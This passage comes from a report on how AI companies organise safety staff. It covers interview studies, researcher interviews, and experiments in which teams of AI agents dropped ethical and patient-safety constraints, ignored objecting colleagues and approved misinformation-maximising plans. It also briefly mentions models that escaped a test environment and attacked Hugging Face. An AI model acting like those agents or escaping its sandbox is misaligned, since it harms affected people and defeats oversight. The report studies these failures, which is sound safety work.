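- Informative: it uses what it learns to show managers where they are wrong and which fixes to pay for first.

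Woods points out that these requirements conflict. A team that keeps questioning managers' assumptions slows them down, so the managers stop inviting it to meetings. The team then knows less about the work and may end up counting things that don't matter. A seat among the top executives can make this worse if it takes the team further from daily operations. A team that works with line managers every day knows a great deal about the work, but it has helped make the decisions it ought to question.

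He calls a related problem "cold water and an empty gun". The safety team raises a question that stops production (the cold water), but has nothing to offer when managers ask how to fix the problem and still meet their targets (the empty gun). Managers put up with this for a while after an accident, but start to work around the team as the memory fades.

Woods would protect a safety team's independence by giving it funding that headquarters does not control, and leaders who are appointed by and accountable to people outside the normal chain of command. This would make it more independent than a central team whose budget comes from top management. In an AI company, the nearest equivalent would be money controlled by the board. He would also make the budget large enough for the team to help the groups it criticises, for example by paying for training in how to respond to anomalies. Woods based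 these ideas on accident investigations and research on decision-making, and did not compare organisations built this way with others.

### What responsible-AI staff reported between 2019 and 2023

Three groups of researchers have interviewed people who tried to influence AI products from inside technology companies. Most of the interviewees worked on "responsible AI", which at the time mainly meant fairness, transparency and harmful content. The interviews took place before AI companies adopted most of their current rules for catastrophic risks, so these studies are best read as a record of how companies worked then.

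Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). They grouped the answers by theme and also ran a workshop at a machine-learning conference. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues held 25 interviews, four of them with machine-learning staff who did not work on ethics, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and conferences. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023 for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024).

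Most product teams did not have to consult these staff. Ali and colleagues asked a director at a large technology company whether he had ever consulted its fairness team. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms, but he said he hadn't needed to. He added that small teams could not "keep on auditing the entirety of products". The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

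An ethics worker in Ahlawat and colleagues' study belonged to a team that had its own engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so its members had to find products to work on. Central teams without a formal role in launches are usually in this position.

When product teams did ask for advice, they often asked after training the model and shortly before its planned release. Interviewees had much better experiences when they joined during the design stage. Advice that would have succeeded early can fail late because it takes longer to follow. Suppose filtering a dataset takes one week before training, but filtering it afterwards means retraining the model, which takes eight weeks. A manager who will accept a delay of up to three weeks will agree to the first request and refuse the second, even though they think the problem matters just as much.

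Product teams that heard of a problem late tended to choose a quick patch. One company added a list of blocked words before public demonstrations of its new products, and the list broke other systems. Late warnings were not always accidental. A manager told Ahlawat and colleagues that product teams sometimes kept their release dates secret.

### Goodwill, reorganisations and rewards

The interviewees had no formal authority, so they relied on being liked. One told Ali and colleagues that he looked for the most influential person on each product team and made sure they were there when he presented his results. Another said they had to message engineers often enough to get an answer but not so often that it annoyed them. A third avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product.

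This approach worked unevenly. Ethics staff spent more time with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on teams that did not, though the teams most willing to take advice probably needed it least. Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 14 worked alone, and several said that coworkers listened to their concerns because they were senior.

Reorganisations could undo months of work by safety staff. An ethics worker who has persuaded a product manager to delay a launch loses that influence when the manager changes jobs, because the next manager makes the decisions. An intern in Ali and colleagues' study had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects the company had already tried. Patent research by Argyres and colleagues seems to point the other way, since it found that inventors' networks outlasted the structure that had produced them, but two inventors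 who have worked together can go on doing so from different departments.

The interviewees also had trouble getting credit for responsible-AI work. Eleven of the 26 people in Rakova and colleagues' study did it voluntarily, on top of their official jobs, and many volunteers did not know how to describe it in a performance review. Those embedded in product teams often had to express their results as clicks, new users or lost customers. In a review based on those metrics, someone who prevents an unmeasured harm appears to have done very little.

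Being consulted did not guarantee influence. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had far more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it, because measurement rarely gets in the way of a launch. One scientist's company had well-defined guidelines and release procedures, but before one major launch, the scientist's team had three months to work and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

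Product teams agreed to changes more readily when a lawyer said the law required them, when they also improved the product, or when the company was in a public scandal. Staff who relied on these arguments learned not to raise problems that fitted none of them, which Ahlawat and colleagues call "minimum viable ethics". One manager said that if fairness work carried no legal risk and clearly hurt the product, there was "virtually no way" to get it done. A safety researcher who learns the same habit will push for a monitor that catches embarrassing answers and drop a test for deception that no customer has asked for.

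These accounts come from people who were willing to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, often because of confidentiality agreements. People with a grievance may have been more likely to take part, or less likely because they were afraid. The researchers heard little from product managers, who might have said that some of the advice was poor. None of the three studies compared central staff with embedded staff doing the same job, so they are much better evidence of how staff lose influence than of how often it happens in each arrangement.

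### What safety researchers at AI companies say changes a decision

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, is comfortable working close to the people who build its models. In a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described his team's role as advisory. If he thinks something is wrong with a model, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan. If she agrees, she can advise more senior people not to launch it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could overrule them both. Shah doesn't want a veto, because he thinks it is unhealthy for a safety team to treat its company as an adversary.

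Shah also thinks outsiders misunderstand why companies turn down safety ideas. Gemini has to follow instructions, respond quickly, work in many languages and meet perhaps a hundred such demands with one set of weights, so a change intended to make it safer can make it worse at something unrelated. His team therefore has more good ideas than it can put into the model. It increasingly wants engineers who will get an obvious improvement working rather than researchers who will look for the ideal one, and those engineers need to work closely with the model's developers.

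Shah's reporting line is unusual because Dragan used to be DeepMind's head of safety and now jointly leads post-training for Gemini. By promoting her, the company put someone who understands safety research among the people who build the model, which may give Shah's team more influence than a formal right to object would. But that influence depends on one person, who now also has to get Gemini finished. If she left, her successor might have no background in safety, and Shah's team would then have much less influence, even with the same place on the organisation chart.

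Neel Nanda, who runs DeepMind's interpretability team and reports to Shah, gave more practical advice in his own interview with 80,000 Hours in September 2025. He said that the people who decide what goes into a model want to know four things about a safety method:

- whether it solves a problem they care about
- whether it makes the model worse at anything else
- how much it costs to run
- how hard it is to build in, including how many other teams have to change their code

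Academic papers often leave out how a safety tool affects ordinary users. A cybercrime detector may catch every criminal in the test data and still be useless if it also interrupts thousands of ordinary programmers. Nanda has also found that busy engineers are much more likely to accept finished code than a request to write it themselves. Measuring the effects on ordinary users and supplying finished code are both remedies for Woods's "empty gun" problem.

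Nanda thinks a researcher can have a great deal of influence as a neutral technical adviser whom decision-makers trust. Such an adviser has to say when a warning is scaremongering, so that people listen when a danger is real. Most of his colleagues, however, produce evidence and working code for the few senior people who advise executives.

Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, argues for working outside the leading companies. As Wiblin summarised her view to Nanda, many researchers would be freer there to choose their own priorities. She was also pessimistic about technical people who join a company hoping to influence its management, because they spend most of their time on research and may lack the skill or time to talk to everyone and build agreement. Nanda replied that there was some truth in this and that people could do much better if they joined with a plan.

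Nanda, Barnes and Shah each recommend something close to the arrangement they work in, which is a reason to discount their advice a little. They also discuss different kinds of influence. Nanda's advice is mostly about getting a method into a model, where access to the code and the engineers is a clear advantage. Barnes's doubts concern a company's strategic decisions, where a researcher's technical access counts for less. Shah largely agrees with those who favour distance when the task is checking. He would like outside auditors to have enough access to learn the details, because they would not share the biases of people inside the company.

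### When product groups consult a central team too late

A central team usually loses influence gradually, and its managers can watch for the signs:

- Product groups ask for its opinion only after they have trained the model.
- It finds out about launches from rumours or from the press.
- It has to ask product groups for money or engineers before it can fix anything.
- It publishes more and more statistics, but few of its recommendations get a reply.

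A famous leader and a promise of resources don't prevent this, as Jan Leike's complaint on leaving OpenAI suggests.

Mandatory consultation is the most common remedy. One company in Ahlawat and colleagues' study began with an optional review, and ethics staff had to go "banging on virtual doors" to get people to use it. The company later made the review compulsory with support from senior managers, after staff had improved the process and product teams had become used to it. At a few companies in Ali and colleagues' study, every new product needed an impact assessment at the start of development, and a committee reviewed sensitive uses. The people who described these assessments generally liked them.

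Neither study measured whether compulsory reviews made products safer. The scientist who was told that the findings didn't matter worked at a company with formal procedures, so a rule that teams must consult safety staff doesn't ensure that anyone listens. Requiring the product manager to answer each recommendation in writing would help, because someone above both teams could then read any refusal and see who made it. This would take little effort, but the interview studies did not test it.

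Several of the 13 groups in Rakova and colleagues' workshop proposed that committees and individual employees should be able to stop an AI system without being overruled. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so their support for a veto is not surprising. A veto held by many people would also stop some good products, and product teams might share less with staff who could use it.

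The timing of a compulsory review matters as much as its existence. Shah warns that if a company has to finish its tests between training a model and releasing it, everyone will want tests that run quickly. DeepMind instead sets its warning thresholds well below the level it considers dangerous, so it can rely on tests of an earlier model or tests from a month before. This gives evaluators more time, as long as capabilities don't jump between models. Shah accepts that this approach doesn't work for a model's willingness to misbehave. A small change in post-training can alter that willingness a great deal, so tests of it still have to come at the end.

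A central team also needs its own engineers. Interviewees told Ali and colleagues that they had to persuade product teams to pay for relabelling a biased dataset out of the product's budget. A central team that can do such work itself asks much less of product teams. The company then has to make sure that product groups don't treat safety as somebody else's job, as some did in that study.

### When an embedded researcher stops objecting

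An embedded researcher hears about problems early but has reasons not to press them. Suppose a researcher sees a 10% chance that a flaw will cost the company $50 million, and fixing it would delay the launch at a cost of $1 million. The expected loss from the flaw is $5 million, so fixing it would save the company $4 million on average. But the researcher's manager will certainly notice the delay. If the researcher says nothing, there is a 90% chance that the flaw will cause no harm, and if it does, many people will share the blame. A researcher who thinks mainly about the next promotion will therefore keep quiet.

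One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said that it was risky to argue loudly for slowing a product down, and that the company's process didn't provide for it. Another had started the AI ethics work at his company and left because he expected to be the one who had to recommend cancelling a product just before launch, with no protection.

Researchers can also stop objecting because they have come to agree with their colleagues. Nanda said he found it "a bit hard" to maintain a very different perspective from the people around him, and that it took active effort. He advised people who find this at least as hard as he does not to join a company with little interest in safety. This kind of capture is difficult for the researchers themselves to notice, because people who change their minds feel that they have learned something, which is sometimes true.

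Lost influence is harder to spot in an embedded researcher than in a neglected central team, because a researcher who has given up may look busy and popular. A researcher who raises fewer objections may have given up, or may now be getting problems fixed before anyone needs to object. To tell the difference, a company can have outsiders test the product and then ask whether the researcher already knew about the problems they found. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that their companies had known about problems that dominated the news after a launch but had not made them a priority. A manager can also check whether the researcher's performance reviews praise only launches and usage, because the researcher will have noticed if safety work goes unpraised.

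A common remedy is a second reporting line, so that the researcher answers to a central head of safety as well as to the host group's manager. This gives the researcher someone to take a concern to without going over the host manager's head, but it does little if the host manager still decides pay and promotion. A new reporting line can also change little in practice. Boeing engineers told the FAA's panel that they still reported to their old supervisors, whatever the organisation chart said. None of the three interview studies tested this remedy.

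The evidence is better for setting pay outside the host group, though none of it comes from AI companies. In the Gujarat trial, auditors reported more honestly when the factory they were checking neither chose nor paid them. In the bank study, banks with well-paid, senior risk officers tended to have smaller losses. An AI company could do something similar by having the head of safety set embedded researchers' pay. The head would need to ask the host group about the quality of the researchers' technical work, since a manager outside the group sees little of it. The head should not let the group's answer count against a researcher who delayed a launch for a good reason, and would have to judge which reasons were good.

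A company can also change what it rewards the host group for. An interviewee in Ali and colleagues' study had been advised that it would change everything if the chief executive made fairness one of the company's main targets. Some teams in Ahlawat and colleagues' study tried setting joint targets with product groups. With joint targets, the researcher and the host manager want the same thing, but only for harms that somebody can measure. An interviewee in the same study had got a fairness measure built into the system the company used to test changes to its products, but found that "having people take action on it is another" matter.

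Changing who pays researchers doesn't stop them from absorbing their colleagues' opinions. Regular meetings with safety researchers elsewhere in the company, or a fixed return to the central team after a year or two, might help them keep a different view. There is little evidence that either works, and both take researchers away from the daily contact that was the reason for embedding them.

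## One responsible person or everyone's responsibility

Changing who pays an embedded researcher does little good if the engineers they work with think safety is only the researcher's job. Many managers therefore say that safety should be part of everybody's job. Their argument is a good one, because no safety team can watch every design decision, and the engineer who makes a decision can usually spot a problem with it first and fix it most easily. The objection is that when everybody is responsible for a job, each person can leave it to someone else.

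### Diffusion of responsibility

People feel less obliged to act when others could act instead, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated it in 1968. Students sat in separate rooms, talked over an intercom, and heard another student apparently having a seizure. Before the victim's voice cut out, 85% of those who thought nobody else was listening went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four other people could hear.

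If five listeners each have a 31% chance of helping and decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. So the victim is no safer with five listeners than with one.

Companies make the problem worse by dividing up the work, because nobody may look at the whole system, and someone who sees a problem may not act on it. Suppose one team filters a model's training data, another trains the model, a third builds the monitor and a fourth builds the product. Each team tests its own part, and each part works. But the new model's dangerous answers are worded in a way the monitor has not encountered, and nobody will find out until someone runs the parts together, which no team plans to do. An engineer who does notice may assume that the monitor's owners already know, or may not have permission to change their code.

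### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can run the same project 30 times with different arrangements of AI agents, which a company cannot do with its staff. They have found something that looks a lot like diffusion of responsibility.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. Each of the 12 tasks set a business goal against an ethical one. Ten were consulting proposals based on real American enforcement cases, such as one for a bank that wanted higher profits from lending. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. Human raters also scored the teams' proposals lower on ethics, giving them an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals.

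The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent split up the task, and any ethical constraint that it did not write into a subtask tended to disappear. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did them without raising concerns. Some agents with broader roles objected by email, but their colleagues ignored them and left them off later emails. Review didn't help much either. In one run, an agent that had written a balanced news-ranking algorithm approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may even make agents check their own work less.

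The effect varied between models. With the newer Opus 4.5, the teams' ethics penalty fell from 0.483 to 0.045 on the consulting tasks but did not shrink on a news-recommendation task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini mostly showed no gap, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

### Nine agents and a sepsis classifier

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigates what causes this gap and how to close it. In the main task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

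The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but they could not do both. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each untreated one, the average cost would be at least $1,445. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 people, so it would miss at least half of the sepsis cases. The agents knew both goals and had to choose between them.

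In one version of the experiment, a single agent built the whole program. In another, a project-manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coder agents that could not message one another. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team scored about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent, which means its program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis cases. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

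Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies, running most combinations of model and remedy about 30 times.

| Remedy | How it worked | Did it close the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone responsible | Every coder was personally responsible for the whole system's safety and had to fix any problem, whoever had written the code | No |
| Escalation | Coders had to report safety concerns to the project manager, who decided what to do | No |
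| Review | Each part needed approval from another coder, a dedicated reviewer or the project manager | No, even when reviewers had to consider the safety of the whole system |
| Group chat | All nine agents could talk to one another | Partly, with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 |
| Safety document | The project manager wrote a safety specification before dividing the work | A little, and inconsistently |
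| Safety lead | One of the eight coders was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any file | Yes with three models, unevenly with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1 |
| Lead and document | Both of the above | Yes, with all five models |

The first remedy told all eight coders to look after the whole system and fix problems in other agents' code, and it failed. Giving similar instructions to a single safety lead usually worked. This contrast is the most useful result for anyone who wants to make safety everybody's job. Extra staff cannot explain the improvement, because the lead was one of the existing coders. Adding a dedicated reviewer for every coder did increase the staff, but it didn't close the gap.

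Escalation had two weaknesses. Someone had to notice a problem before anyone could escalate it, and the project manager could read the team's files but not edit them.

### Testing, discovery and fixing

To see why some remedies worked, the researchers had another AI model read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, discovered that it was failing patients, and tried to fix it. The model had to support every "yes" with a quotation.

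Srinivasan and colleagues then used regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, on 1,054 runs with all five models. They estimated how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team and how much of that gain remained after accounting for testing, discovery and fixing. The safety score runs from 0 to 1, so a gain of 0.264 is about 26 percentage points.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain left after accounting for the three behaviours | Share explained |
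|---|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | +0.264 | +0.064 | 76% |
| Lead and document | +0.318 | +0.120 | 62% |
| Document alone | +0.152 | +0.144 | 6% |
| Group chat | +0.125 (not statistically significant) | +0.032 | 74% |
| Single agent | +0.241 | +0.039 | 84% |

About 76% of the safety lead's benefit, or (0.264 − 0.064) ÷ 0.264, was associated with somebody testing the whole program, seeing the harm and trying to repair it. Attempting a fix had the strongest association, with a safety score 0.358 higher, compared with 0.096 higher for testing. The document seems to have worked differently. It did not make agents test more, but probably made them more cautious when they wrote their own parts, which would explain why it added to the lead's benefit.

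The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the arrangements caused the gains in the second column. The shares explained are less certain because agents weren't randomly assigned to test or fix anything. Caution that arose for some other reason might have increased both the testing and the number of patients treated in a run.

A program that treated everyone would catch every case, but each additional patient treated costs $3,500, so a higher safety score isn't necessarily better in this task. The researchers used the single agent as their target because it had to weigh both safety and cost while considering the whole problem.

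### Weaker results on other tasks

In a second task, agents built a program to choose 50 news articles from 90. They had to keep misinformation to 5% of the list and reach 5 million views, and again could not do both. Even the most popular 50 articles would have drawn only about 4.3 million views, and 72% of them were misinformation.

Teams did worse than single agents here too, by 12 to 17 points with four of the models and by 3 points with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on sepsis but the smallest on news, so a company can't predict how a team will behave from one test or from the model's general ability.

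The safety lead alone produced a gain of only 0.015. The lead and document together gained 0.085, compared with 0.124 for a single agent, and left Opus 4.6 about 8 points short. Testing, discovery and fixing explained only 23% of the gain from the lead and document together, and this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Agents in ordinary teams discovered harm in about 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task. The transcripts showed diffusion of responsibility, but it explained much less of the difference.

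For the consulting proposals, the researchers appointed an independent ethics lead with authority over the team but outside its normal chain of delegation. With Opus 4.1, which had a clear gap on this task, adding the ethics lead was enough to raise the team's ethics score above the single agent's, and adding a safety document raised it further. Supporters of independent safety staff recommend something similar, but the experiment did not compare this ethics lead with one inside the chain, so it can't show whether independence made the difference.

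### From agents to people

All the agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments ran on Claude models. They worked for short periods and had no careers, budgets or friendships to protect. When the project manager made a coder the safety lead, nobody resented the lead or cut its staff, and it could rewrite any file. A human head of safety rarely has that much power. Unlike these agents, human engineers can remember the last accident and worry about their reputations, so telling everyone to take responsibility may work better with people.

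The problem created by dividing the work is the part most likely to carry over to people, because it does not depend on anyone's motives. If no team has the job of testing the whole system, cooperative and well-meaning staff can all do their jobs and still miss the failure. NASA's safety staff had the records of O-ring damage before Challenger, but analysing the trend was nobody's job. It also makes sense for a human lead to have both the duty to test the whole system and the power to change it, since testing shows the lead what to change and the power lets them do more than write reports.

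The experiment provides much less evidence about the effects of pay, promotion and pressure from above. A human safety lead can see the harm and still keep quiet, as some of Boeing's authorised representatives did, so naming one responsible person is only part of the remedy.

The results apply directly to AI companies that give their own research to teams of agents. Testing a single model does not test a team built from it, so a company should test both. It should also write safety requirements into the plan before an agent divides up the work, and make one agent responsible for checking the combined result. If agents are writing training code for the next model, a mistake that falls between two subtasks could affect every product built on that model.

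However, an agent acting as safety lead is no substitute for a responsible person. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, so the lead may miss the same problems as the other agents. The experiments also used cooperative agents and did not test what happens when the lead tries to deceive its developers. A person still has to decide what the lead should check and be able to stop the whole team.

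### Microsoft's network

People in large companies can't all report to one safety lead who reads every file. Companies with hub-and-spoke arrangements, such as Microsoft, try to solve this problem by putting local staff in each product group.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes a Responsible AI Council led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Vice presidents from every part of the business sit on it, and leaders in each division put its policies into practice. Below these leaders, "responsible AI champions" in the product groups help engineers follow the rules written by the central Office of Responsible AI.

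Microsoft's *Responsible AI* (2026) describes how the company's own IT department uses the system day to day. Engineers register a new AI project while they are still designing it and name the champion who should review it, so the champion can give advice while changes are still easy to make. Before release, they complete a longer assessment covering the project's data, possible harms and safeguards. If the project uses generative AI or has a sensitive purpose, experts from outside the product group join this assessment, representing the central office, security and privacy.

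Champions have some of the weaknesses of other embedded staff. Microsoft chose early adopters and enthusiasts for the role, and at least one champion is also a principal software engineer. Like the volunteers Rakova and colleagues interviewed, champions may get little credit for the extra work. When engineers can choose their own champion, that champion may also feel some pressure to be agreeable.

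Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, or about ten every working day. It also reviewed more than 450 sensitive uses, such as systems that affect people's access to health care. No small central team could examine that many projects in depth, so employees answer a few factual questions and a tool determines which requirements apply. This saves time, but it means that how closely a project is reviewed depends on its own team's answers. Microsoft has added quality checks to catch projects placed in the wrong category.

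These figures measure how busy the network is. They would be the same if reviewers had improved every product or none, so they can't show whether Microsoft's arrangement makes its products safer.

### Security champions

Software companies have used a similar arrangement for longer to protect their products from hackers. A developer or tester on a product team, called a security champion, takes on extra responsibility for security, usually with training and advice from a central security group.

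The best data come from the Building Security In Maturity Model, or BSIMM, a long-running survey of security practices. Assessors interview about 20 people at each company and record which security activities it carries out from a list, such as training developers or setting standards. In *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, Weir, Migues and Williams analysed assessments of 211 companies made between 2008 and 2020. The median company had 800 developers, six people in its central security group and no security champions.

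Weir and his co-authors counted how many of 73 activities each company's central group carried out. The count had a correlation of 0.56 with the size of the central group and 0.69 with the combined number of central staff and champions, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Weir and his co-authors write that the combined number explains 69% of the variation between companies, but the share of variation explained is usually calculated by squaring the correlation, which gives 48% for the combined number and 31% for the central group alone.

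Companies with more champions tend to do more security work. But larger companies tend to have more champions and do more security work anyway, and the number of developers alone had a correlation of 0.49 with the activity count. Part of the relationship is also automatic, because creating a champion network and training its members count as activities. The same problem affects a figure from Synopsys, which ran the survey and reported that firms with champions scored 25% higher on average in the fourteenth edition. Synopsys also sold security services, so it had an interest in the result. None of these figures measures break-ins or flaws that reached customers.

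Champion networks are also hard to keep going. Many of the 70 companies assessed more than once had created or abandoned a network between assessments. Networks have since become more common. In the fifteenth edition of Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, 67 of the 121 firms surveyed (55%) were creating or expanding one, compared with 42% in 2020, although the two editions covered different sets of firms.

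Companies had to have a central security group to be included in the survey, so it supports adding champions to a central team but provides no evidence about champions who work without one. Weir, Migues and colleagues had expected central groups to do less for developers as developers took on more security work, but both did more. *Infiltrating Security into Development* also found that security specialists spent less effort policing developers. When security became everyone's responsibility at these companies, the central group remained, but its job shifted towards setting standards and supporting other teams.

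### One owner for each risk, or one for all of them

A company can also divide responsibility by type of risk, as OpenAI did with its Preparedness work. This has a clear advantage over a single owner, because nobody is an expert in everything. A biologist can judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a dangerous virus, but probably can't judge whether its code would break into a bank. Each risk also has someone who will notice if the company neglects it.

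The weakness of giving each risk its own owner is that some failures involve several risks at once. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the incident involved their hacking ability, their willingness to go beyond their task and the security of the test environment. Three specialists could each have judged their own part acceptable by assuming that another part would prevent an incident. The number of pairs of risks grows quickly, from three pairs for three risks to 276 for 24, which is far too many to give each pair its own owner.

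Microsoft divides responsibility for risks and tries to keep track of them with a central catalogue. The catalogue lists dozens of risks, in categories including security, privacy and psychological harm, and the company uses it both before release and when something goes wrong afterwards. A shared list helps people see which risks have no owner, but somebody still has to test whether two safeguards fail together.

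A single owner can order that test and settle disputes between specialists, but can also become a bottleneck, and the work may lose its protection if that person leaves.

No study has compared the two arrangements inside AI companies. The sepsis experiment comes closest, but it divided the work by component, not by risk, and had only one kind of harm to prevent. It suggests that specialists and a single owner are compatible, since the eight coders kept their separate parts when one of them became responsible for the whole. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement, in which specialists for each risk report to Saachi Jain. Whether it works the same way depends on Jain having the time to test the risks in combination and the power to change what other teams have built.

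## Choosing a structure: a procedure and a worked example

A company can list its safety work, decide separately whether each item belongs in a central team or a product group, and base its organisation chart on those decisions. The rules in the procedure below are inferences from the evidence about laboratories, checkers and safety teams, and no published study has tested them together. The example company and its figures are imaginary.

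### Four questions about each piece of work

Before anyone looks at the organisation chart, someone, usually the head of safety, lists the safety work the company needs. Each item should be a single job. "Making the model honest", for example, is two jobs, because the people who train a model to be honest should not be the only ones who test whether it is. The company then asks four questions about each item.

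| Question | Why it matters | What the answer mainly settles |
|---|---|---|
| How long until someone can use the result? | Managers with a launch to meet borrow people from slow work | Budget and review date |
| How many products share the benefit? | One group will not pay for something that helps them all | Budget |
| Could a finding delay the group that hosts the work? | The host has a reason to discourage the finding | Manager and stopping power |
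| Does the work need daily access to training runs? | People outside the run learn of problems late | Access and seating |

Research needs central funding if its results are several product cycles away or would help every product, for the same reasons that kept the five hypothetical product groups from funding a shared project. If one product would get the whole benefit within months, its group should pay for the research.

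A safety team whose findings could delay a product group's work needs a manager outside that group, even if the team sits with the people whose work it checks.

How much power staff have to stop work is a separate decision. They might only be able to advise, pause a job for a few hours, or block it until someone senior settles the dispute. A short pause causes little disruption, so fairly junior people can have the power to order one. Each item also needs a review date, when managers will look at how the arrangement has worked. Setting the date in advance makes it harder to break up a team because of one bad quarter, or to keep it out of habit.

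### An imaginary company with 100 safety staff

Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, one model-development organisation and four product groups, which sell a chatbot, a coding agent, a medical assistant and a search tool. All four products run on the same model. The questions might get these answers:

| Work | Staff | Usable in | Who benefits | Could it delay the host? | Daily access to training? |
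|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon alignment and interpretability research | 20 | Years | All products | Rarely | No |
| Alignment training for the next model | 22 | Weeks or months | All products | Yes, if unfinished | Yes |
| Evaluation of capabilities and behaviour | 18 | Weeks | All products | Often | Yes |
| Monitoring and shared safeguards | 18 | Days or weeks | All products | Yes | Yes |
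| Safeguards for a single product | 12 | Weeks | One product | Sometimes | No |
| Product review | 4 | Days | One product each | Often | No |
| Testing of the whole system | 3 | Days or weeks | All products | Often | Yes |
| Internal audit | 3 | Months | The company and the public | Sometimes | Records only |

The company could then choose these settings:

| Work | Manager | Budget | Stopping power | Review |
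|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon research | Head of safety | Central, with fixed computing power | None | Projects yearly; the team after three years |
| Alignment training | Head of model development | Model development | None, but the release gate requires the work | After each main training run |
| Evaluation | Head of safety | Central | Head of safety can block the next stage | Every six months |
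| Monitoring and shared safeguards | Head of safety | Central, rising with use | Staff on duty can halt a job | Every six months |
| Single-product safeguards | Product head | Product group | None | Every quarter |
| Product review | Head of safety | Central | Can refer a launch to the head of safety | Yearly |
| Whole-system testing | Head of safety | Central | Can require a fix before release | After each release |
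| Internal audit | Board committee | Board | None | Yearly |

Twenty long-horizon researchers are enough for five projects of four people, so the company can tolerate several failures. They can work on saved copies of models. Nobody may borrow these researchers without the head of safety's consent. The team gets at least three years because Argyres and colleagues found that central research budgets took about that long to have a clear effect.

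Alignment training has the most people because it recurs with every model and involves the data, the reward models and the training code. The head of model development manages these 22 researchers and can redirect them quickly when a run goes wrong. The same manager could cut their work short, so the release gate requires evidence that they finished it. A company that worries more about this danger than about speed could reasonably put the team under the head of safety instead, and the evidence doesn't show which placement is better.

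Of the 18 evaluators, four cover biological and chemical weapons, four cover cyberattacks, four cover AI self-improvement, and six test for deception and similar misbehaviour. All 18 sit with the training team, but the head of safety decides their pay after asking the model developers about the quality of the evaluators' technical work.

Monitoring has to continue day and night. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five once holidays and illness are included. Keeping two on duty takes ten, which leaves eight of the 18 to build and maintain the filters and monitors that all the products share. Staff on duty also need to be able to stop a job themselves. In the September incident at OpenAI that 日本時事新聞 described, someone began checking the alert within minutes, but the job ran for hours.

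Product heads manage the 12 engineers who each build safeguards for a single product. Five work on the coding agent, which acts on customers' computers, three on the chatbot, three on the medical assistant, and one on the search tool. They do not approve their own work. Each product group also has a reviewer who reports to the head of safety, so review follows a hub-and-spoke structure in which the central safety team sets the reviewers' pay.

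Three engineers test the model, its filters and each product in combination. One is the designated safety lead, a role that helped teams of AI agents in the sepsis experiment. Between them, the three auditors need to understand training, read code and conduct an investigation, and a much smaller team could not do all of this.

In total, 63 people work under the head of safety, 22 under the head of model development, 12 under product heads and three under the board committee. The head of safety reports to the chief executive and runs neither research nor a product, as the EU's Code of Practice recommends. The board committee sets the head of safety's pay, so the chief executive can't cut it after an unwelcome decision.

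### Deciding who can say no

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for safety cases in frontier training are a useful model for deciding who can stop a training run. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, a second employee writes a "dissent report" that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. The senior leaders in charge of a run are also accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

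The imaginary company copies the dissent report, the automatic pause and the head of safety's veto. At OpenAI, the head of safety has reported to a research executive since July 2026, so one veto holder may depend on another for pay and promotion. In the imaginary company, the two report to separate managers below the chief executive.

A veto will sometimes block a safe model, so the board committee should be able to meet within days, hear both sides and lift the block, giving its reasons in writing. If the committee takes a month to meet, the head of safety will come under great pressure not to use the veto.

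### Budgeting for chips as well as people

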